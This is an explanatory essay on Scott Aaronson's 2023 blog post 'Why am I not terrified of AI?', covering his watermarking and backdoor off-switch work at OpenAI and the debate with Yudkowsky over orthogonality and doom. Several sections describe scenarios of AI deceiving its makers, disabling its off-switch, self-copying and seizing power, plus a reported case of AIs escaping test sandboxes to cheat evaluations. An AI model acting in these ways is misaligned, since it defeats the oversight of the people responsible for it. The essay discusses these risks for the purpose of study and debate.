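# Scott Aaronson's "Why am I not terrified of AI?"

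## What was Aaronson asked, and where did he stand when he answered?

*Why am I not terrified of AI?* is an essay by Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. He published it on his blog, Shtetl-Optimized, on 6 March 2023. In it he explains why he does not share Eliezer Yudkowsky's expectation that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task) would kill everyone. Yudkowsky, a writer, has warned of this for more than twenty years.

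Aaronson's field is quantum computing, and he had studied AI only for a year or two in graduate school, around 2000. In the spring of 2022 OpenAI, the company behind the GPT language models, invited him to spend a year working on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. He told Daniel Filan (2023), host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he was very sceptical at first because so many people knew more about AI than he did. He accepted partly because GPT and the image generator DALL·E had amazed him.

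The question in the essay's title came from rationalist friends Aaronson visited in the San Francisco Bay Area about a week before he wrote it. The rationalists are a community that grew up largely around Yudkowsky's writing. His friends asked why he wasn't more terrified, and how he could defend OpenAI at all when its partnership with Microsoft had just baited Google into the race that everyone had hoped to avoid. Aaronson answered that his job was to make OpenAI's products safer, and asked whether they would rather he stopped. They said they loved what he was doing and only wondered why he didn't seem "more sad and defeated" as he did it.

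### The work at OpenAI

His main project was a watermark for machine-written text, meant to make it harder to pass off GPT's output as a person's in term papers, propaganda or impersonation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate token *i* a probability $p_i$, and the software then draws one at random. Aaronson replaced the random draw with a rule whose choices only look random. The software uses a secret key to compute a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for each candidate, based on that candidate and the few tokens before it, and picks the candidate with the largest $r_i^{1/p_i}$.

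Suppose the model gives "hill" a probability of 0.9 and "slope" 0.1. If their secret numbers are 0.5 and 0.8, their scores are about 0.46 and 0.11, so "hill" wins. "Slope" would win only with a number very close to 1, such as 0.95, which would give it a score of 0.60. To anyone without the key, each word appears exactly as often as the model's probabilities specify, so the text loses no quality. Anyone with the key can recompute each token's secret number r from the finished text and add up $\log(1/(1-r))$ over all the tokens. The total is unusually high for watermarked text. Aaronson told Filan he could prove that the number of tokens the detector needs grows as $(1/\delta^2)\log(1/\alpha)$, where δ is the average entropy per token (roughly, how much choice the model had) and α is the tolerated error rate. A list of prime numbers can hardly carry a watermark because it leaves the model almost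 no choice.

A prototype by the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner needed a few hundred tokens for a reasonable signal. Aaronson conceded that having a second AI paraphrase the text would defeat the scheme. He said so in a lecture to his university's Effective Altruism club, which he published as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2022), who dates the lecture to 14 November 2022, wrote that none of his own talks on the subject had come close to it.

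In the other project, which bears more directly on doom, Aaronson proposed to use a backdoor as an off-switch for an AI. Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues had shown how the trainer of a shallow neural network can plant a backdoor, a secret input that makes the network produce whatever the trainer chose. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, even a user who can see every parameter cannot feasibly detect it. Many readers took this result as bad news for anyone hoping to understand networks by looking inside. An AI might suspect that the off-switch existed, but it should not be able to remove it without rebuilding itself from scratch and perhaps losing abilities it wanted to keep. Whether the construction works in deep networks was an open problem when Aaronson spoke.

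### The Orthodox AI-doom case

Yudkowsky and others expect an AI that wants to remove its own off-switch. This sounds like fiction to a newcomer, and the reasoning behind it takes several steps. Aaronson calls their position the Orthodox AI-doom case.

Aaronson accepts the premise that engineers could build something much smarter than the human brain. He sees nothing in physics that rules it out, and he notes that mundane things such as energy supply and the width of the birth canal have limited the brain. Such a machine might be to people what people are to orangutans.

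In the usual story, which Aaronson (2022) retold in the lecture, somebody puts a superhumanly intelligent AI in charge of a paperclip factory and asks for as many paperclips as possible. The AI invents a molecular technology that can turn the whole solar system into paperclips. Forbidding that step wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can list every step worth forbidding, and in a world full of powerful AIs, one owner who forgot to forbid something could cause the disaster. On this view, the AI's intelligence wouldn't make it kinder either, because of the Orthogonality Thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

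A machine with such a goal has a reason to hide it. It can work out that its makers would switch it off if they knew, and that it could then make no paperclips. So it behaves helpfully while it is weak, then disables the switch or copies itself across the Internet when it gets the chance. The makers therefore learn little from years of good behaviour, because a friendly AI and a patient hostile one would look the same.

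In the last step, the AI takes over. It might, for instance, message a laboratory and trick the staff into making self-replicating nanobots, then use them to kill everyone before anyone can respond. The Orthodox remedy is therefore to stop building larger systems until researchers understand them well enough to explain mathematically why they will do no harm. In *Quips are what I've got* and the posts around it, Aaronson (2023) called the position intellectually consistent, "with conclusions that follow neatly from premises". He lacked confidence in the premises, especially the premise that the AI would plot in secret.

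### "Reform" alignment

For years Aaronson had a different complaint about alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend. He had followed the debate since around 2006 without joining in. Even if he agreed that a superintelligence might one day kill everyone, he asked in the lecture, "What do you want me to do about it?" He thought a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory, so that something outside the researcher's head can show when an idea is wrong. Alignment had neither, so he saw a risk that the field would work on whatever its leaders thought important. He changed his mind because of GPT-3 and DALL·E. There was no risk of either destroying the world, but researchers could test safety measures on them and see the results.

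Aaronson named the resulting outlook "Reform" alignment, after the liberal branch of Judaism. In a November 2022 post, *Reform AI Alignment*, he listed eight ways it differs from "Orthodox" alignment. He summed it up as "Whatever the worry, start where you can make progress!" in his slides for a 2023 talk in Montenegro.

| | Orthodox | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the outcome | A few elite engineers, within a decade or two | AI together with war, climate and politics |
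| Public outreach | Of limited value | Close to a moral duty |
| Main danger | A deceptive AI with a strange goal | At least as much, bad people with powerful AI |
| Research on existing systems | Of limited interest | One of the few sources of feedback |
| Speed | From harmless to murderous in hours or days | A slow trainwreck, visible decades ahead |
| A drastic act to stop dangerous AI | Perhaps necessary | Might cause the calamity |
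| Mainstream science | Too slow to help | Needs to be on board |
| Intelligence alone | Enough to seize resources | Needs power, machinery and probably human allies |

Some readers objected to how Aaronson had divided the field. One, in the discussion *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment*, thought the religious labels were good only for splitting it into tribes. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher closer to the Orthodox, replied under Aaronson's post that the first four rows of the comparison were lopsided but basically right and the last four were unfair. He pointed out that even Yudkowsky had often spoken of a transition lasting something like six months. He took it as obvious that an AI would need electricity and helpers, and thought the real question was how hard it would be for the AI to win helpers by pretending to be nice. He also asked how the failures of an image generator could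 show which safety methods would work on an agent that might be deceiving its testers.

That is the hard question for the Reform programme. In his conversation with Filan, Aaronson answered that deception should develop gradually, like every other ability. Somebody had asked GPT for a sorting program that secretly mistreated the number five, and it had produced code with a condition named "not five" that tested whether the number was five. Aaronson compared this to a preschooler's attempt at deception. He thought people should see many AIs that lie badly, and can learn from them, before any AI plots one perfect move against humanity. He argued that if a continuous line runs from GPT to a dangerous AI, a line should also run from today's safety measures to the ones that will matter. If there is no such line, he said, "then maybe there's less to worry about in the first place".

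The first half of this is reasonable, but the second is weak, because a break in the line is exactly what the Orthodox fear, and Aaronson admitted that nobody could rule out an arbitrarily sharp turn. If one came, he said, humanity was probably doomed and could have done little about it, because it would have had to halt progress without a reason that the rest of the world could see. One such reason, he said, would be an AI that deceived people for a purpose of its own, copied itself over the Internet and covered its tracks. Another would be a measurable ability, perhaps at hacking or at open mathematical problems, that was projected to reach a range people had agreed in advance to regard as dangerous.

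### "Should GPT Exist?" and the Faust parameter

Two weeks before the March essay, Aaronson defended the existence of language models in *Should GPT exist?* (Aaronson, 2023). He wrote it on 22 February, after a week in which Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had declared its love to one reporter and berated another. His main reason was curiosity. A second kind of entity capable of conversation had appeared on earth, and he wanted to hear what it had to say. He also noted that a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT and that, as far as he knew, it had killed nobody. He argued that if safety advocates described every rude or mistaken answer as a dangerous failure, the public would stop listening before the serious dangers arrived.

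Aaronson said he constantly thought about a comparison with the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. The activists felt certain that they were saving the world from meltdowns, waste and the spread of weapons. Aaronson argued that by making reactors ever more expensive, they forced a greater reliance on fossil fuels and so helped bring about the climate crisis. One reader objected that most activists must have expected oil to run out soon and couldn't have foreseen this. That may excuse them, but it also supports Aaronson's point that confident people can badly misjudge the results of stopping a technology. He took the episode as a reason to distrust any detailed scenario for the coming decades, including utopian ones.

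Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. His examples included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the quantum theory of gravity and the nature of consciousness. He said his own parameter "might be as high as 0.02".

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *Kelly Bets on Civilization*. He agreed that technology in general was "a great bet" and that excessive caution had done vast harm. But he argued that other technologies "fail in predictable and limited ways", whereas pursuing one that could destroy the world means staking everything, which a sensible gambler never does.

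The Kelly criterion is a rule for how much gamblers with an edge should stake. If a bet wins with probability *p* and pays *b* units of profit for each unit staked, the share of one's money to stake is $p-(1-p)/b$, which maximises the average logarithm of wealth and hence its long-run growth. With Aaronson's figure of a 98 percent chance of winning, an even-money bet justifies a stake of 0.98 − 0.02, or 96 percent. The stake reaches 100 percent only when winning is certain. Holding back the other 4 percent matters when the bet is repeated. Someone who stakes everything thirty-five times in a row has a chance of 0.98³⁵, about 49 percent, of having anything left. The average fortune is then some 17 billion times the starting sum, but all of it comes from the cases in which every bet wins.

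Several of Alexander's readers attacked the analogy. Some pointed out that the rule maximises utility only for a gambler who values money logarithmically. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the rule forbids staking everything at any risk of ruin, whether one in a billion or one in fifty, so it cannot show that 2 percent in particular is too much. Another reader argued that refusing a technology outright is the all-in bet, and another that research is a series of small wagers, which one can raise or lower as the results arrive. This last reply works as long as civilisation can survive losing each wager, which is the point in dispute. None of these objections changes the fact that repeated risks accumulate, but that fact applies less to Aaronson's bargain, a single gamble for all the answers at once, than to a company that would accept a 2 percent risk anew with every model.

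Tom Bouely, a reader of the March essay, asked whether Aaronson would really bet his children's lives on those odds. Aaronson replied in the comments that the answers might let his children live for millions of years, or save them from whatever would otherwise have killed them. In February he had weighed catastrophe against knowledge, but now he was weighing lives against lives. That position is easier to defend, but it depends on how likely the knowledge is to save anyone, and he gave no figure for that. He also didn't address Bouely's reminder that everyone else's children were part of the stake. He mentioned that Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger much nearer to the Orthodox camp, found a Faust parameter of 2 percent fine or even low, but disputed that the actual danger was anywhere near that small.

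### The essay in outline

Aaronson opens the March essay by agreeing with people alarmed about AI on one point. He writes that events have refuted many of the academics who said what AI would never do, and he refuses to defend their position. He then gives a reason for his calm that he calls emotional: fear of a mind because it is alien and clever reminds him of the people who tormented clever children, and of worse persecutors. Next he argues that intelligence and goals are less independent than the Orthodox case requires. Near the end, he puts the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction at about 2 percent, and he favours continuing the research "with extreme caution".

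Aaronson told one commenter that the philosophical parts apply only if it becomes impossible to think of AIs as anything but individuals. If they remain tools, alignment is a technical problem of the kind he was already working on at OpenAI.

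## Is fearing a superior intelligence like bullying a gifted child?

Aaronson begins his emotional argument by retelling the Orthodox AI-doom case in words that "could make sense to a medieval peasant". In this version, an alien has arrived that may soon be far cleverer than us. It might be plotting to kill us, and its friendliness so far proves nothing, since it could be waiting for its moment. Unless we can shackle it completely, we should destroy it first.

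Anyone who had never heard of AI, he argues, would recognise this way of thinking. School bullies think like this about nerds, and so do administrators who hold gifted children back. He adds Mao and Pol Pot, who sent intellectuals to work in the fields, and antisemites from the biblical Haman to the Nazis. (He published the essay a few hours before Purim, when Jews drown out Haman's name.)

Other children bullied Aaronson, and his schools made him do the same rote mathematics as everyone else until he dropped out and started college at fifteen. He calls the rejection of that worldview "the North Star of my life". He has tried to be consistent, so when he began to meet people cleverer than he was, he resolved to befriend and learn from them. Now the doomers ask him to fear a superintelligence "solely because it's alien and because it's so smart", before it has harmed anyone. They might even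 ask him to use the muscles he has and it lacks to unplug it.

Aaronson knows the comparison is loose. He expects that Yudkowsky could list thirty differences, starting with the size of the gap in intelligence. The gap between the mathematician Évariste Galois and an average school bully is tiny compared with the gap between Galois and a superintelligence. Aaronson doesn't try to rebut this. He says the question of why he isn't more terrified is an emotional one, "and this is my emotional answer".

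Taken that way, the answer succeeds in explaining why someone who thinks superintelligence is possible might not dread it, but it is not evidence about what a superintelligence would do. For example, one sympathetic reader, Michael M, found it "creepy" to imagine keeping a mind that exceeds us in every way as a child forever, yet he still guessed that the chance of doom was around 10 percent.

### What the persecutors got wrong

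The comparison is persuasive because the bullied children were harmless, the Jews were not plotting against anyone, and Haman's story about them was false. A town that shuts its gates against an approaching army isn't persecuting the army. So the doom view is comparable to the persecutors' view only if its claims about AI are also false, and the analogy can't show whether they are. Aaronson nearly makes this point in the comments, where he says the process that marked the Jews for death was "as far as can be from scientific or rational".

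Aaronson's phrase "solely because it's alien" also misdescribes what Yudkowsky fears. One of the claims that Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to deny was that an AI needn't hate people to hurt them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else (Caplan 2016). In *Will AI Destroy Us?*, a 2023 round table whose transcript Aaronson published, Yudkowsky said that people probably end up dead if something much smarter than they are "does not care about you one way or the other". It might want the space and resources that people take up, or want to stop them from building a rival AI. Or it might build so many power plants that the earth became too hot to live on. Yudkowsky fears great ability combined with goals that leave people out. On this reasoning, an equally strange and clever mind that cared about people would be no threat.

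The peasant's version is uncomfortably accurate in one respect, though, because the Orthodox do hold that an AI's good behaviour is weak evidence of good intentions. When people treat each other this way, it is a mark of persecution, because nothing the accused does can clear him. The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's former co-blogger, has made a related charge, that people who worry about AI "other" the AIs and want too much control over the values of the future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this charge in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024). In his next essay, he called parts of Hanson's critique implausible but thought Hanson was "pointing at a real discomfort". The discomfort doesn't show that the suspicion is mistaken, but it gives the doomers a reason to say what evidence, other than behaviour, could clear an AI.

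### Is there anybody to bully?

A commenter called dankane pointed out that part of alignment is deciding which AIs to create, and that declining to have children because you aren't sure how they would turn out is very different from bullying a nerd. Aaronson accepted this, then qualified it. Preventing nerds from existing seemed to him less bad than killing them, but still bad, and he said the Nazis would have been evil even if they had "merely" sterilised Jews. Dankane replied that sterilisation is wrong because it takes away living people's freedom to have children, and that the proper comparison was a couple who choose to have none.

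Dankane is right about this, and Aaronson never answered the second reply. But when another reader, fred, brought up abortion, Aaronson "wholeheartedly" endorsed the right of every person and every company to refrain from creating a superintelligence. Fred objected that not creating something is different from creating it and then asking whether to end it. Aaronson then amended his principle, with a grin, to a right to write the code and never run it.

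That right covers only people who decide for themselves, whereas Yudkowsky wants to stop everybody. At the round table he called for an international treaty that would put AI chips in monitored data centres, and for a willingness to destroy any centre built outside it. People could fairly complain that such a treaty restricted their freedom, but an AI that was never built could not complain. The bullying analogy therefore has very little force against the main demand of the Orthodox, that nobody build the machine.

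The comparison has more force once the machine exists, if the machine can be wronged. Christopher, another commenter, denied that it can. He wrote that people are sacred because nobody designed them, while engineers built AI from the ground up, so when an AI "dies" we lose only the labour that went into it. But a child assembled from chemicals would still feel pain, and its origin would be no excuse for hurting it. Aaronson didn't reply to Christopher, but he told a different reader that he didn't know whether a machine could be conscious. He still doesn't, and in *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026) he calls consciousness and subjective experience "extremely mysterious".

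The hidden off-switch that Aaronson proposed at OpenAI fits poorly with the analogy, because planting one in a gifted child would be sinister. Putting one in an AI is reasonable if the AI is a tool or if the danger is serious enough.

Anthony Sinclair, who had also been a nerdy and unpopular schoolboy, objected to the framing as "Nerd Identity politics". He argued that a sense of victimhood can outlast the weakness that caused it. Some nerds now have billions of dollars and could change billions of lives, he said, and they make effective bullies because they still think of themselves as the bullied. Aaronson asked whether Sinclair would tell people who had suffered other childhood traumas to "just get over it" and acknowledge their privileges. That reply fairly defends Aaronson's right to feel as he does, but it does not answer Sinclair's question of whether memories of being bullied at school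 are a good guide to a technology that rich companies control. A reader called Tyson later worried that AI might give the bullies "nerd power for free".

### A tool or a someone

Aaronson finds it entirely plausible that AI will transform civilisation as a set of tools that can no more plot against us than Windows 11 can. AI safety would then matter a great deal, but it would resemble aviation safety, nuclear safety and cybersecurity. If we instead face "a desperate losing war" against an alien, he writes, "I don't yet know whether I'm on the humans' side or the alien's", and he would like to hear the alien's side of the story first. A few weeks later he wrote that he had no belief system for deciding questions of cosmic magnitude.

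Aaronson thought that both possibilities, AI remaining a tool and AI becoming a superintelligence, favoured near-term safety research, which doomers tend to think hides the real threat. If AI remains a tool, such research already addresses the right problem. He explained his view of the other possibility to an AI practitioner who had complained that the whole discussion was tedious and that more ordinary concerns deserved the attention. Aaronson answered that he couldn't claim 99 percent confidence that the doom scenario would not arrive in his or his children's lifetimes. But he had searched his beliefs, conscience and emotions as thoroughly as he could, and it was still unclear to him whose side he should take if a superintelligence did come. He concluded that the field would do well to work on relatively near-term harms.

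This follows easily enough in the case of tools, but not at all in the other case. Someone who can't tell which side of a war deserves to win has a good reason not to start it, and that supports delay at least as much as it supports watermarks. Aaronson's better argument for near-term work is that existing systems give researchers feedback. That argument comes from his "Reform" outlook and doesn't depend on whose side anyone is on.

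The fork also has a gap. Calling an AI "someone" credits it with both the ability to plot and a point of view that deserves a hearing, but an AI might have the first without the second. It could plan, deceive its makers and resist being switched off while experiencing nothing, and the Orthodox case requires no more than that. On 7 August 2026 Aaronson himself described systems that fit neither half of his fork well. He wrote that AIs were breaking out of their testing environments and hacking into servers to steal data, though only to cheat on evaluations and not for "any strange goals of their own devising". Windows 11 doesn't do that, but people can want these systems contained without thinking they have a side of the story.

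### Whose side?

A reader called hnau asked in the thread why a mind that understands everything and needs nothing from us should be even slightly compatible with human values. Aaronson asked in return: if such a mind concluded that he shouldn't exist, shouldn't he want that too, or at least "want to want" it? Hnau would resist anyway, on the grounds that we owe the universe no loyalty if it doesn't care about us.

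Aaronson thought hnau had changed the subject. He wrote that there may be no ultimate reason for us to exist, but there is also none for us not to, and a superintelligence might well endorse both conclusions. He was asking about a mind that understood everything and concluded that we positively should not exist, and how anyone could call it wrong without denying that it understood everything.

That is a good question if "should" refers to a fact that enough understanding would reveal. Hnau evidently doesn't think it does. But the commenter TGGP pointed out that the danger doesn't depend on who is right. An AI could use our atoms, and the things we depend on, to make something else. People have driven many species extinct by destroying their habitats to make the land more useful, without malice and without deciding that the animals ought not to exist. TGGP was not a doomer, and expected AI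 to be a tool of whoever used it.

Aaronson didn't answer TGGP in the thread. Under a later post, *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future* (2023), he granted that humans had displaced less intelligent species and that more advanced civilisations had wiped out less advanced ones. Fred had offered a more hopeful answer in the original thread. He said that keeping humanity around would take a minute fraction of a superintelligence's resources, and that it might do so because we had created it. But people mostly don't look out for ants, though stepping around them would take almost no effort, so Fred's answer helps only if the AI places some value on us.

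Yudkowsky once took the alien's side. "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity", he warned in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), and "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them". Hanson assembled that collection to discuss Vernor Vinge's idea of runaway growth in intelligence beyond the human level. Yudkowsky had written his contribution by 17 August, when Hanson (1998) announced in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* that the comments were online. A reader named Jordan quoted the declaration under Aaronson's essay.

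The young Yudkowsky's reason was that superintelligences would be better than people at working out the ultimate good and bringing it about. He thought that if they exterminated you, their reasons would be so compelling that you would "helpfully commit suicide" if you were as intelligent as they were. Aaronson asked hnau almost exactly this. Yudkowsky also told programmers never to try to control an AI "except with truthful logic". He allowed that if morality depends on the observer, he could be "suicidally wrong".

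Yudkowsky came to think he had been. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he writes that he had imagined "should" as a kind of pure compellingness that would bind any mind that worked it out. He had assumed, without noticing, that whatever could compel every possible mind must be what humans mean by "right". His change of mind doesn't prove his later view correct, but it makes him a poor fit for the bully in the comparison, because he started with more trust in alien minds than Aaronson professes and lost it over a question about what morality is.

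## Do greater intelligence and better goals go together?

The young Yudkowsky assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and then do it. The Orthogonality Thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), contradicts this. Bostrom pictured intelligence and final goals (the things an agent wants for their own sake) as two axes at right angles, with possible agents at more or less any point on the plane. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, a definition that doesn't include kindness or wisdom.

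Yudkowsky's article about the thesis on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, begins with the same claim, that such agents can exist. He adds a strong form, in which a strange goal adds no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal itself. If aliens offered humanity a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same plans.

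When Yudkowsky sent him back to the Arbital page, Aaronson replied that he had never denied that paperclip-maximising superintelligences exist somewhere among the possible designs. He rejects the practical claim that we can infer nothing about a mind's goals from its intelligence, even for the minds we are likely to build. He compares the paperclip maximizer to a person with an IQ of 180 who has mastered philosophy and science but now cares mostly about heroin. Such people exist, but he thinks it normally took some effort to separate their intelligence from their goals.

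Aaronson left it to Yudkowsky to say whether this amounted to rejecting the strong form or whether the view he rejected needed a new name. It probably does, because the strong form is about how hard it would be to build a given mind on purpose, whereas the practical version is about which minds engineers will get, partly by accident, from the methods they use. Someone could believe that a paperclip maximizer is no harder to build than a benevolent machine and still expect training on human writing to produce something closer to the benevolent machine.

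### How large an angle?

Aaronson calls his alternative the Pretty Large Angle Thesis. The name is a joke about orthogonal lines, which meet at 90 degrees, while his angle is somewhat smaller. He gave no figure, but the cosine is a natural way to quantify the angle, because the correlation between two quantities is the cosine of the angle between them (once each is measured from its average). An angle of 90° gives a correlation of 0, 80° gives 0.17 and 60° gives 0.5.

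Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence and goodness of goals both follow bell curves among the AIs people might build, and take an AI two standard deviations above average in intelligence. If the angle between them is 90°, the chance that its goals are worse than average is 50 percent. At 80° the chance is 36 percent, and at 60° it is 12 percent. So even if intelligence and good goals fairly strongly tend to go together, a brilliant machine could still have bad goals, and better-than-average goals may not be good enough anyway. One exception is enough for Yudkowsky's argument, since, as he said at the round table that Aaronson transcribed, "Any superintelligence anywhere is everyone's last problem". The Pretty Large Angle Thesis could therefore be true and the Orthodox AI-doom case could still hold, though with less certainty.

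### Does education improve goals?

Aaronson's main reason for thinking the angle is below 90° is education. Anyone who accepts the practical version, he writes, has to regard knowledge as a benefit only in those who already share their values, and should prefer everyone else to stay ignorant. He rejects the practical version because he thinks knowledge makes people morally better. He allows for exceptions, such as A. Q. Khan, and says the world would have been better off if Khan had never learned to build nuclear weapons. But he thinks education has, on the whole, improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, and he credits it with the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. The paperclip maximizer of the Orthodox story would know human moral philosophy better than any human, which would help it deceive us, but would never use that knowledge to question its own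 directive. Aaronson accepts that such an AI is possible but doesn't think it would be trivial to create.

Joshua Zelinsky, a commenter, replied that one can believe in both the Orthogonality Thesis and education. He said the typical human brain may be built so that learning brings it closer to values we agree are good, but that this is a fact about one type of brain. Another commenter, Dankane, asked why knowledge couldn't be good in itself and still do harm when bad people use it.

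Zelinsky and dankane seem to have been answering an earlier wording of the essay. Zelinsky quotes it as denying that a believer in the orthogonality thesis could regard education as good in itself. Where the quotation has "good in themselves", Aaronson's text now has "instruments for moral betterment", and it mentions only the practical version of the thesis. Aaronson accepted dankane's point in the comment thread, so he probably changed the sentence to meet it. He then argued that a believer would still have to ask what people want before deciding whether to educate them. Dankane thought this uncontroversial, and asked whether the world wouldn't be better if North Korea didn't know how to make nuclear weapons.

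The new wording does not answer Zelinsky's objection, which is more serious. Children already have some capacity for sympathy, which a school can build on. Jisk, a commenter, guessed that 80 percent of human values are common to absolutely everyone and that Hitler and Gandhi differed by "a couple parameters tweaked". The percentage is invented, but education has only ever been tried on a narrow range of minds. Another commenter, Christopher, pointed to the chess program Stockfish, which will never behave morally however well it plays. He thought that more intelligence gives any mind a better grasp of whatever it was trained to value, so it would make people more moral and lead a paperclip maximizer to make more paperclips.

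Even among people, intelligence and good goals are only loosely linked. Tom Bouely pointed to brilliant scientists who did evil and talented professors who exploit their graduate students. Aaronson answered that kindliness, in his experience, doesn't correlate at all with education or intelligence, but that the ability to make "morally justified decisions even in novel or unfamiliar situations" clearly does. The distinction is plausible but a bit awkward for him, because nearly everyone he has met had at least some kindliness to guide their judgement, and the Orthodox worry is about a mind that has none.

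A reader called Lattice thought Aaronson's claim would be frightening if it were true. If intelligence makes people more moral, AI breaks that link by giving intelligence to people who never developed the morals to go with it. Lattice expected "a billion racist Shakespeares" long before one artificial general intelligence. This argument assumes that the AI does whatever its user wants. If the AI's own intelligence brought better goals, it might refuse. But the argument works as long as AIs are obedient tools, and Aaronson shared the worry behind it. He told another reader that, for the near future, he feared terrible people misusing AI much more than an AI with terrible intentions.

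### The Second World War as a test

Aaronson also describes the Second World War as a "civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis". He argues that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted the more intelligent and thoughtful people. He says the professors who became Nazis were mostly second-raters who resented their betters, though the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan were among the few exceptions. The Allies had Bohr, Fermi, Turing and von Neumann, and the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Karl Popper. He calls this perhaps his best reason for optimism.

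Aaronson's argument from the Second World War is not very good, and his readers raised several objections. Bouely brought up Fritz Haber, who developed chlorine gas as a weapon for the German army, and the engineers whose rockets, built by concentration-camp slaves, fell on Britain. Haber's gas was used in the First World War, so it isn't evidence about the Second, but it does count against any close tie between brilliance and decency. Aaronson replied that the Nazis had scientists who built horrific weapons "but the good guys had better scientists". Noah pointed out that the Red Army did by far the most fighting against the Nazis, on behalf of a government that had purged its own intellectuals. TGGP thought Germany's side lost because it was smaller, as smaller sides usually do, and noted that it had also lost the previous war, before there were Nazis. gmoo recalled that von Neumann, one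 of the heroes on Aaronson's list, had argued for a pre-emptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

Even if Aaronson has the history right, his story is about clever people moving towards the better side, in many cases because the other side wanted to kill them. As a commenter called Quill observed, a refugee's wish for freedom or safety doesn't make the refugee more moral. So the war might show that decent societies gain talent, but Aaronson needs to show that talent makes people more decent. The story would have some bearing on an AI that had to recruit human helpers, as he thinks a hostile one probably would, because a monstrous AI might struggle to attract good helpers. It has no bearing on an AI that can do its own research.

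### Does a language model have a goal?

The paperclip maximizer has one fixed goal. Aaronson asks what ChatGPT's goal is. It could be to be friendly and helpful, to minimise the error in predicting the next token, both, or neither. He suggests that powerful AIs may likewise have partial goals, goals that change, or goals that depend on how one looks at them. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed in the comments that there was no reason to expect a superintelligence to pursue a single goal obsessively. He added that if AIs did stick to the objective people gave them, reducing the risk would be less of a problem.

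This is a good criticism of the paperclip story, but Yudkowsky's position doesn't depend on that story. In his comment he described a maximizer of some "weird-complicated-set-of-things-none-of-which-is-Goodness". At the round table hosted by the writer Coleman Hughes, where Aaronson was also a guest, Yudkowsky explained where he expected such a set to come from. Natural selection selected only for reproductive fitness, but it produced creatures that want many things that used to go along with fitness, because "wanting things is an effective way of getting things". He expects training to do the same to an AI. On this view, intelligence brings wanting with it but doesn't determine what the agent wants.

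An AI with no fixed goal isn't obviously safer than one with a fixed goal. A reader called raginrayguns compared the kind without a fixed goal to the Martians in Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land*, who might decide to blow up the Earth for more or less aesthetic reasons. Yudkowsky said at the round table that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, was much more controllable than GPT-4. Another reader, Darian, questioned orthogonality by noting that humans have escaped the goals of natural selection, since they can be celibate or start a nuclear war. This shows that an intelligent species can drift away from the goals of the process that shaped it, but not that its new goals will be good.

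### If the machine wants to be wise

Aaronson's last argument, a single sentence, is that if "the pursuit and application of wisdom" is one of an AI's goals, then he is "just enough of a moral realist" to think the AI won't harvest the iron from our blood. A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, so a sufficiently wise mind could discover them the way it might discover a theorem.

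If moral realism is true, there are moral truths for an AI to discover, but it might not care about them. Aaronson makes his claim conditional on the AI wanting to apply wisdom. Such an AI will act on the moral truths it finds, provided they are the sort he expects. But somebody has to give it that goal, and nobody knew how to do so reliably, which is the alignment problem. Christopher, who is also a moral realist, saw no mathematical reason why training should favour such a goal. RobertW asked whether a machine that mastered human ethics could also invent any number of other ethical systems, master those, and come under their influence instead. A wise machine might be able to tell which system was right if there are moral facts, but otherwise it has no particular reason to prefer ours.

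### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky commented that all of Aaronson's evidence came from humans, who share most of their emotions and desires, tend to reflect on themselves from similar angles, and in recent times share a lot of culture. He argued that the effect of intelligence on human motives might not carry over to "utterly alien beings". He claimed that reflection has several fixed points, not that a paperclip maximizer never reflects on itself.

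If $R(v)$ stands for the values an agent with values $v$ would adopt after thinking them over, then $v$ is a fixed point when $R(v)=v$, meaning that more thought would not change the agent's values. Marbles released anywhere in one valley come to rest at the same spot, but this doesn't show where marbles released in another valley would settle. Similarly, if humans all start in one valley, their moral progress may be real, but a machine that starts in another could reflect indefinitely without becoming friendly to us.

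Aaronson replied that he was talking only about the minds people are likely to design, or to be able to design. He expected these to be "more, well, GPT-like", learning about the world and about what they ought to do in it "as part of the same package". He acknowledged that his evidence came from humans, specifically himself, since he was introspecting and blogging rather than proving theorems or doing experiments. But he thought the main disagreement was over how much anyone could learn about future AIs by sitting and thinking, and he was "a few orders of magnitude more pessimistic" about that than Yudkowsky.

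Dankane then asked why, in that case, introspection reassured Aaronson. Aaronson answered that he was far from confident. His uncertain analogies only lowered his probability that AI destroys the world to the point where he no longer knew how to compare it with the probability that AI saves it. Dankane later objected that one species in which intelligence and goals are somewhat related doesn't justify anything near the 98 percent confidence implied by Aaronson's estimate of the danger.

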